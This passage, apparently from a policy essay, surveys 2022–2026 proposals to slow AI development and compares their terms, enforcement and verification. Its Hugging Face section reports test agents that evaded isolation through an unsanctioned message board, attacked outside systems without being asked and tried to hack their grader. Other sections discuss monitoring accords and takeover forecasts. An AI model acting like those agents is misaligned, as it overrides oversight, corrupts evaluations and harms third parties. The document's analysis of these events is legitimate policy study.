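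That favours the bold case over the cautious ones, but the estimates come from people whose incomes differed only modestly and who were risking only their own lives. Nobody has observed someone whose consumption has grown 55-fold, and utility could look logarithmic at today's incomes and still have an upper limit. Economists may therefore narrow down γ for ordinary decisions without learning its value for this one.

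The rate of growth is easy to measure after the fact. Measuring how fast safety work reduces the danger is much harder. Researchers can count how often a system fails their tests, but a falling count may mean either that the system is safer or that it fails in ways they have not thought of. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety work as uncertain from the start, which seems right.

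There is no historical record from which to estimate the chance of extinction. Experts can still offer estimates, and evidence about how present systems behave can make some more credible than others. But no forecasting method can reliably distinguish an annual risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, and in Jones's logarithmic case that difference reduces the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero.

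The best length of delay can range from months to decades depending on whose lives count, which no measurement can settle. Surveys could show how much people care about descendants they will never meet, but a government would still have to decide whether to give those descendants more weight than the public does.

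## Proposals to slow AI and the replies, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, proposed delays to the most capable AI ranged from two weeks to about fourteen years, and some people wanted to stop it indefinitely. Some proposals covered the training of large models, others only superintelligence, and others the use of new models to design their successors.

### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

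Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which AI Impacts published in December 2022, argued for taking restraint seriously but did not specify how long a delay should last or what condition should end it. It listed ways to slow AI: researchers could refuse to work on more capable AI, laboratories could publish less, governments could limit the production and sale of computer chips, and scientists could agree in advance on precautions, as biologists had at Asilomar.

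Grace doubted the common belief that AI is an arms race that a careful country or company has to win. In an arms race, each side is better off arming no matter what the other does. That may not hold if the weapon is likely to kill its makers along with everyone else.

In an invented example, two rivals each have a well-being of 100. If one builds powerful AI alone and everybody survives, the builder gets 150 and the other gets 50. If both build it, each has an even chance of coming first, so each can expect 100 if everybody survives. Extinction counts as zero and is more likely if both build it.

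| One side's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger (10 per cent alone, 20 per cent in a race): hold back | 100 | 45 |
| Low danger: build | 135 | 80 |
| High danger (40 per cent alone, 60 per cent in a race): hold back | 100 | 30 |
| High danger: build | 90 | 40 |

When the danger is low, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. When it is high, each side should hold back if it expects the other to do so, and build if it expects the other to build. Both would then gain from being able to reassure each other. But this works only if both believe the danger is high, because a government that thinks the risk is 10 per cent will race even if the true figure is 40.

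### The six-month pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that everyone followed them. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

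The letter left important terms open. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing it had used to train GPT-4, so a competitor could not easily tell whether a planned model would be more powerful. The six-month pause was a minimum, and the signatories did not say what should happen if the rules were not ready by then. They wanted rules that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a demanding standard for a new field to meet in six months.

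No leading laboratory announced a pause after the 2023 open letter calling for one. Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched his own AI company that July. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since written that slowing down made little sense in 2023.

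### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

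This ban would last longer than the 2023 pause but prohibit less, since companies could go on improving AI for medicine or driving. It resembles the mirror-life scientists' recommendation, which also lasts until there is evidence of safety. However, biologists would recognise a mirror bacterium, whereas an AI company may not know before training a model whether it will be superintelligent. To enforce the ban, governments would have to limit something they could observe earlier, such as the computing used in training, which would also block some harmless models.

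The first condition is also hard to judge. Scientists can study weaker systems, but agreement about a system nobody has built must rest partly on extrapolation. The statement did not specify how many scientists had to agree or who would count them. A government could show public support through a vote, but citizens would presumably first want to know what the scientists thought.

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders took up a similar idea, pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes his push as the more extreme alternative to what the companies were then offering.

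### A delay until 2040

By mid-2026 AI was doing more of the work of building AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, made a more ambitious proposal in July. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had described how a race to superintelligence might end in disaster. According to Axios' *First look*, the group now wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" as part of a deal among all major powers. Companies in several countries would improve their models slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Thomas Larsen, a co-author,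 wanted the change to take perhaps a decade rather than a single year.

Besides losing control of AI, the group feared mass unemployment, governments having no time to make policy, and a few companies or countries gaining too much power. Delay alone does not address that concentration of power, so the plan also spreads development among many companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, wanted companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers a model learns in training) so that outsiders could check their work.

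A company that reveals its methods in this way helps outsiders find dangerous mistakes, but also helps anyone who wants to build the same system secretly. Amodei wants companies to guard their algorithms as well as their weights, mainly to keep them from China. His plan therefore conflicts with the proposal for openness, although both would slow AI down.

Kokotajlo did not expect politicians to accept the plan soon, but he told Axios it was good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that probably would not listen.

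### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves. During the test, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, reported in August after an investigation that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, not to steal the answers.

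In September, Amodei (2026) described the agents in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a "fanatically devoted collective". He wrote that they had attacked targets without being asked, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. METR's account of the motive makes this look less like fanaticism and more like the failure Wiener described in 1960, when he imagined a machine that wins a war game on points and loses the war. The incident is still nearly as worrying, since hundreds of agents pursued a score by means OpenAI had not intended.

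Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argued that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, using a network of hijacked computers. This forecast assumes that abilities will grow quickly and that safety work will not correct the faults in time. The incident is good evidence that the faults existed in 2026, but weak evidence of how soon agents will be able to do damage on that scale. Amodei added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

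### Amodei's three steps

The Hugging Face attack was one of two reasons that Amodei gave for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He wanted companies to pace their work, not to stop training models. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess models during training as well as afterwards.
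- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the others comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Banking supervisors already work inside some banks, so the arrangement has a precedent, and it would let competitors believe one another's promises. But evaluators can only report that a company is moving too fast. Someone else has to decide what "too fast" means and make the company slow down.

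The second step has a limit that Berkowitz quotes from the essay. If democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei noted in November that the American laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. In September he had hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. On his own figures, the democracies could not get that much time by themselves unless they first increased their lead, which he hoped to do by denying China advanced chips.

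### Company heads divide

The essay appeared on 12 September. Within nine hours, according to Berkowitz, the heads of the other three leading American developers had endorsed a slower pace. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

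Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Altman expected progress to remain rapid, but slower than it could be, because monitoring and careful arguments for a model's safety take time and money. Hassabis had already proposed an industry-funded body, based on the regulator of American stockbrokers, to set standards and test models. Musk wanted competitors to test one another's models for a week or two before release, since they have the expertise and a reason to find faults.

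Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, arguing that every laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faced heavy liability if it failed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, also thought market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. But liability is no help against extinction, and it is a weak incentive to prevent any disaster that would bankrupt the company, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

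Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, suspected that those companies wanted that control. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, the proposal was either an election trick or an attempt to use regulation against competitors.

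Sacks's test is reasonable but stricter than it looks. A company that believes slowing down is worthwhile only if others do too has a reason to wait for them, as in the example of the two rivals. The suspicion is also reasonable, because rules that a large company can easily afford may ruin a small one. Looking at who would have to comply helps check it. Amodei's later legislative proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes, so they would mostly burden Anthropic and its largest rivals.

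### Washington, Beijing and the accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. He called the opposition to AI a "sick conspiracy", according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026), and told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he considered the warnings exaggerated. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

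China's government also objected to the calls for a slowdown. TechRadar reports that it associated them with a "Cold War playbook", and that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fearmongering and confrontation would "serve no one's interests". Chinese state media called the slowdown an American strategy of containment, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

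The charge has some basis in Amodei's essay, which describes a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger" to the world. He wanted China to cooperate on safety but also to stay behind. A Chinese official could object to this much as Soviet officials objected to the Baruch plan. But the charge does not mean that the danger is invented. The same agents could attack Chinese computers. Trump made the opposite complaint, that a slowdown would help China, and was no more willing to discuss one.

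European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao, but Amodei had not asked anyone to halt it. Much of the official response addressed the idea of a complete stop, which is easier to reject than a delay of some months.

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that developers should set up four layers of control:

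- monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest.

None of these measures restricts how fast a company may improve its models. The accord also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies had accepted responsibility. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had wanted each company to look after its own safety, made a real concession in accepting an outside auditor, but the accord is otherwise much closer to their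 position than to Amodei's.

The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline would not restrain AI development in either country, but it could help if each government suspected the other of causing an accident.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

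American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but companies may each decide independently to slow down. The subscribers therefore have to show that the executives made an agreement and did not merely share an opinion. Public messages of support on one Saturday seem fairly weak evidence of an agreement, particularly as nobody had settled how much to slow down.

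If the companies made an agreement, a concern for safety might not protect them under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court answered that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the argument to Congress. An agreement to use the same tests for their models would be easier to defend than an agreement to delay releases, because it restricts competition less.

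Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty, because the companies would not have to agree on a limit if Congress set one for everybody.

### Five principles and a speed limit

Amodei asked for such legislation on 30 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

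- A company assesses the risks every time it begins to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers that they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and also training or use inside the company, through a defined procedure.
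- Every frontier company admits outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company waits for a set period before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- The law moderates how fast AI's abilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want companies to escape liability by complying with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in Amodei's essay, agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

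The new idea is a waiting period, which Anthropic has set at 14 days for itself. During that time, its staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to the Reuters report that Parekh cites.

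The delay this causes is shorter than the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them do *k* times as much research each day, the work they do during a wait of *W* days would have taken *W*/*k* days with the new model. The delay is therefore *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
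|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore slows AI development only slightly when AI contributes little to AI research, and more as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown. If each model has to help design the next, the rule also limits development to about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

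A company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, not just with its immediate predecessor. They would also need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate.

Anthropic also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security, and it has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. These steps partly meet Sacks's challenge. But Parekh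 notes that Amodei described them as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the day. The rise suggests investors did not expect the steps to cost the company much, though other news may have contributed.

Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any attempt to regulate AI, and that Congress was unlikely to have the votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate.

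### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons for carrying on: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits will be great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states applies to any slowdown, whatever it is called, that lasts longer than the democracies' lead. It doesn't apply if the authoritarian states stop too. The benefits of AI are a stronger reason against long delays than short ones, and a six-month pause would delay those benefits less than the extra year or two he wanted in September.

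The main point of disagreement is Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely. He would continue building it until evidence persuades him that this is impossible, while signatories of the 2025 statement would wait for evidence that it is possible. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his belief more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself. Amodei replies in effect that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices. He says that competitors became more interested in a safety practice after people who joined Anthropic told them it was the reason for their choice.

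The law he proposes could still produce a pause. Under his fifth principle, as Parekh describes it, companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security. If safety work stalled, they could not train models beyond that level until it caught up. This temporary prohibition would be much like the one in the 2025 statement, which also has a condition for ending it, but it would begin only when safety had fallen behind.

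| Proposal | What would stop or slow | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2022 | AI research in general, by various means | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Shared safety rules, though the letter did not make them a firm condition |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
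| AI Futures Project, 2026 | The approach to superintelligence | Until 2040 | The date, with development continuing slowly until then |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of new models to improve later ones; models whose safety lags behind | 60 to 90 days for each model; no fixed time at a threshold | The end of the wait; matching gains in safety |

### Whether a slowdown is against progress

Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm backs many AI companies, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI is wrong. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He listed the precautionary principle and talk of existential risk among the enemies of progress.

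Amodei accepts much of the argument that people will die if AI is delayed, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose AI will eventually prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths. If a year's delay in AI delays all of its medical benefits by a year, it results in 20 million more deaths, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of everyone alive. A six-week delay results in over two million more deaths.

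But the same arithmetic can favour delay. Extinction would kill over eight billion people, so a year's delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. The case for delay would be weaker if AI also greatly lengthened lives, as Bostrom assumed in his paper on timing, and stronger if clinical trials, rather than the models, determined how soon patients got new treatments. Andreessen is right that delay can kill people, but his claim about "any deceleration" is too strong, because he would have to show that no delay could prevent more deaths than it caused. Calling the deaths murder does not help to show this, and someone could equally call it murder to release a system too early.

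Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but counts safety as part of progress. In his essay *Towards a philosophy of safety* (2022), he argued that deliberate work has made people much safer over the past few centuries. On this view, a company that spends six weeks making a model more secure is making progress, just as engineers do when they make a bridge less likely to collapse.

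Crawford later distinguished technologies that nobody can use safely, those that are safe only with great care, those that are safe unless someone is reckless or malicious, and those with which nobody can do serious harm. If superintelligence would be too dangerous for anyone to use, building it would set progress back even if it were a great technical achievement. If it would be safe with great care, trained operators and good rules may be enough. People who agree with Crawford about progress can still disagree about which group superintelligence belongs in, and therefore about whether to pause AI development.

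Amodei and Altman mostly use "progress" to mean growth in AI's abilities. Amodei promises that "progress will still seem fast", and Altman that it will stay rapid. This reassures customers and investors, but in saying it they concede that slower improvement means less progress. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, an online essay, describes the resulting difficulty: questioning the development of artificial general intelligence "can feel like challenging progress itself", so people who privately want more caution keep quiet.

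Some campaigners for a pause reply that a pause would itself be progress. If rival companies and governments learned to stop a dangerous technology together, they would have gained an ability that people lacked in 1946. Philosophers who count institutions of peace as "social technology" could agree. This is a good argument that the ability would be progress, but whether using it would improve people's lives depends on how dangerous the technology is and what people do during the pause. A pause in which nobody did any safety work would leave the danger unchanged and delay the medicines that the technology could help develop.

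### Carlsmith on the benefits and dangers of restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considers the arguments for and against slowing AI in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), published in March. He argues that safe development depends on progress in safety work, the ability to judge how dangerous the next step is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Safety work takes time even if AI does most of it. If people need more time than a race allows, and nobody can slow the race, they will fail. He thinks opponents of restraint who admit that this situation is realistic are, in effect, planning to die if it happens.

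This is a strong reason to develop the ability to slow down, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", but a weaker reason to slow down at any particular time. A driver wants brakes before knowing whether there is an obstacle ahead. Carlsmith also thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably already be holding back a good deal, even though this would delay the benefits.

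His doubts are mostly about how restraint would work between countries. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of chips from a few suppliers, which gives governments something to control. Better algorithms are much harder to control, and they let people do more with fewer chips. Suppose a treaty stops all large training runs, but a secret project has a hundredth of the chips it needs. If better algorithms halve the number required each year, the project will have enough in less than seven years. If they cut it to a third each year, it will take a little over four. Limiting chips alone would therefore delay such a project for years, but not indefinitely unless algorithmic research slowed too.

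Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping all further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe. An agreement only to stop has fewer details to settle. But the countries involved would eventually want to resume, and would then need a common body to evaluate new systems. That body might need to see each country's algorithms and other secrets. The October 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but creates no body to apply them.

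Restraint could also do harm. An international body that approved every step might concentrate power over AI in very few hands, much as Tabarrok feared a world government would. Democracies might give up their lead to authoritarian governments. A clumsy rule could turn the public against safety measures without making anyone safer. A long pause might end in the sudden progress that Bostrom warned of, which would leave society little time to adapt. This danger is greatest when a pause stops the use of AI but not the research and manufacturing behind it.

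Carlsmith does not think these dangers justify having no way to slow AI development. He is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international agreements, though somewhat more hopeful about regulation. He thinks political support for restraint could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and points out that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale when they wanted to.

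## Whether von Neumann's objections apply to AI

Carlsmith's worry about secret AI projects resembles von Neumann's argument that any country could gain by breaking a ban. Von Neumann also thought nobody could separate harmful techniques from useful ones, and that prohibition went against the ethos of the industrial age. He was thinking mainly of nuclear energy and the climate, and AI differs from both in ways that strengthen some of his objections and weaken others.

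### Separating dangerous AI work from useful work

Von Neumann's claim that useful and harmful techniques can't be separated fits AI at least as well as it fitted nuclear energy. Training a frontier model produces many abilities at once. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can also find them for thieves to exploit. Companies can train a model to refuse some requests, but they can't easily teach it to repair software without also teaching it to attack software.

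Research on making AI safe is also hard to separate from research on making it more capable. This is why Amodei thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense". The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so they had few of the faults that researchers needed to study. Amodei compares work on their alignment to learning about human psychology through "experiments on bacteria", and calls today's models a gold mine of insight.

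If only a limited amount of delay is possible, this is a good reason to save it for later. It doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have been wasted, because some preparations take years and don't need a capable model. For example, chips that reveal how their owners use them would make any later slowdown easier to check. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that developing secure versions of these chips would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

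Amodei's argument could also justify waiting at every stage, since researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use it as well as what companies train.

One of Grace's readers doubted that a government could slow AI without slowing safety research, and suspected that it might slow safety research more. How much this matters depends on where the danger comes from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. Some of the danger comes from the use of powerful AI systems and builds up each month, while the rest comes from training stronger systems and builds up with each gain in ability. Safety knowledge reduces both.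 In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, with half the danger from each source.

Suppose a rule halves the speed at which AI's abilities grow. If we use Gan's figures and assume the danger is split equally at every stage, the outcome depends on how the rule affects safety research.

| Safety research under the rule | Chance of catastrophe |
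|---|---|
| Full speed | 43 per cent |
| Two-thirds of full speed | 74 per cent |
| Half speed | 88 per cent |

The rule makes people safer if it slows safety research by less than about a third. If it slows safety research as much as AI development, companies know no more about safety when they reach each level of AI ability than they would have without the rule, and they spend twice as long at that level. The reader's objection is therefore serious, but it applies more to badly designed rules than to slowing AI in general. The one-third threshold depends on Gan's assumptions, which describe a scenario and are not estimates. Lawmakers can also exempt safety work, as Anthropic does during its 14-day wait between models.

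Another advantage of limiting the largest training runs is that it separates making new models from using existing ones. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, people could keep using today's AI, and developers could get permission to build specialised systems for medicine or driving. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that to get the most from AI, there was "simply no need" for superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2025), who also signed, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he did not think the statement asked anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

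Fry may be right about many of the benefits, but Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to do that. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up some benefits. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded its limit by mid-2025, so companies could not train new general models even as large as those.

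### A draft agreement against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, the research institute that published Grace's study of Szilard. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft therefore limits the number of calculations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
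| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as safety evaluations |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

To enforce these limits, governments would track chips. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) would have to keep it in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² calculations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their larger groups of chips, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any. Owners could keep their chips, though small groups might have to go to a shared data centre.

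Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think that fewer than 100 H100s might be quite difficult to find.

Limits on chips would not be enough for long, because better algorithms have been cutting the calculations needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds a year. If that rate continued for three years, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²², which 16 unregistered H100s could perform in 27 days. Eventually home computers might be powerful enough to be dangerous. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the calculations needed by a factor of about seven.

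This is close to von Neumann's argument that the parts of technology are intertwined in the long run. In response, Scher and colleagues propose banning research that would advance frontier AI or make the agreement harder to check. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check this part of the agreement. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, which makes secret work easier to detect. But AI will probably automate much of the research, and interviews with experts will then reveal less about it. The paper leaves open exactly which research a treaty should ban. Von Neumann would have expected that to be the hardest question, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train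 may do the same for a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They concede that advances in algorithms, or a new kind of AI that needs far fewer chips, could defeat it.

### Whether enforcement needs a world authority

Von Neumann thought that only an authority of great "scope and perfection" could enforce a ban. The body in the draft would have a much narrower scope. Its Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, which would have to agree on any new action. Either could veto the decisions of the technical staff, and each could check on the other with its own satellites and intelligence services. The Soviet Union disliked Baruch's plan partly because it would have lost its veto over punishments. This arrangement avoids that problem, but the Council could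 be unable to act if one member accused the other of cheating.

The United States and China could start the agreement but could not make it work alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too and nobody else did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so it would have to cooperate as well. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and could accept chip inspections in the same way. Other countries might join for security and access to AI, or to avoid sanctions.

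Rival states have accepted inspections before. The United States and Russia carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. Neither arrangement required a world government. However, START I took effect in 1994, after the Cold War, so better relations may have made the inspections possible, as von Neumann would have expected.

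The Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the world survived. Scher and colleagues do not think the world could survive one misaligned superintelligence, so they want an agreement that never fails. Their authority would be much smaller than the one von Neumann described, but it would have to work almost as perfectly. Technical work on verification does not settle whether countries would accept it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for instance, assesses whether methods such as chip tracking and inspections are feasible, but leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles.

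A temporary pause is easier to enforce, because enforcers only have to discover cheating in time to respond. Gan uses a model to estimate how long two rivals might keep such an agreement out of self-interest. In Gan's example, one country is six months behind, and it learns so much from the leader that it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. After two years, the follower could therefore catch up in under six months if it cheated.

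As this time shrinks, the leader has to monitor more closely, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. If both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot sustain a pause at all. The AI Futures Project wants a verified pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any of these.

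Gan's results depend on assumed values for what each country gains from cooperating, and on chips continuing to accumulate. A treaty that limited chip production should therefore last longer. On the other hand, Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets inspectors might learn. The exact number of months matters less than the conclusion that rivals might keep a pause for a year or two without first settling their other differences. Even a pause that short may be worth having, as with von Neumann's military secrets.

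Von Neumann's argument about cheating also assumes that the cheat would benefit. That assumption fails for a superintelligence nobody can control, which is Grace's objection to the idea of an arms race. But a government that accepted her point might still secretly build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, to gain a military advantage.

### What polls show about the ethos

Von Neumann's claim about the ethos of his age is partly about what people value, and polls give some evidence of that. In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development in the country. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought it too fast, 8 per cent thought it too slow, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right, with a margin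 of error of 2.9 percentage points. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans*, a poll published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

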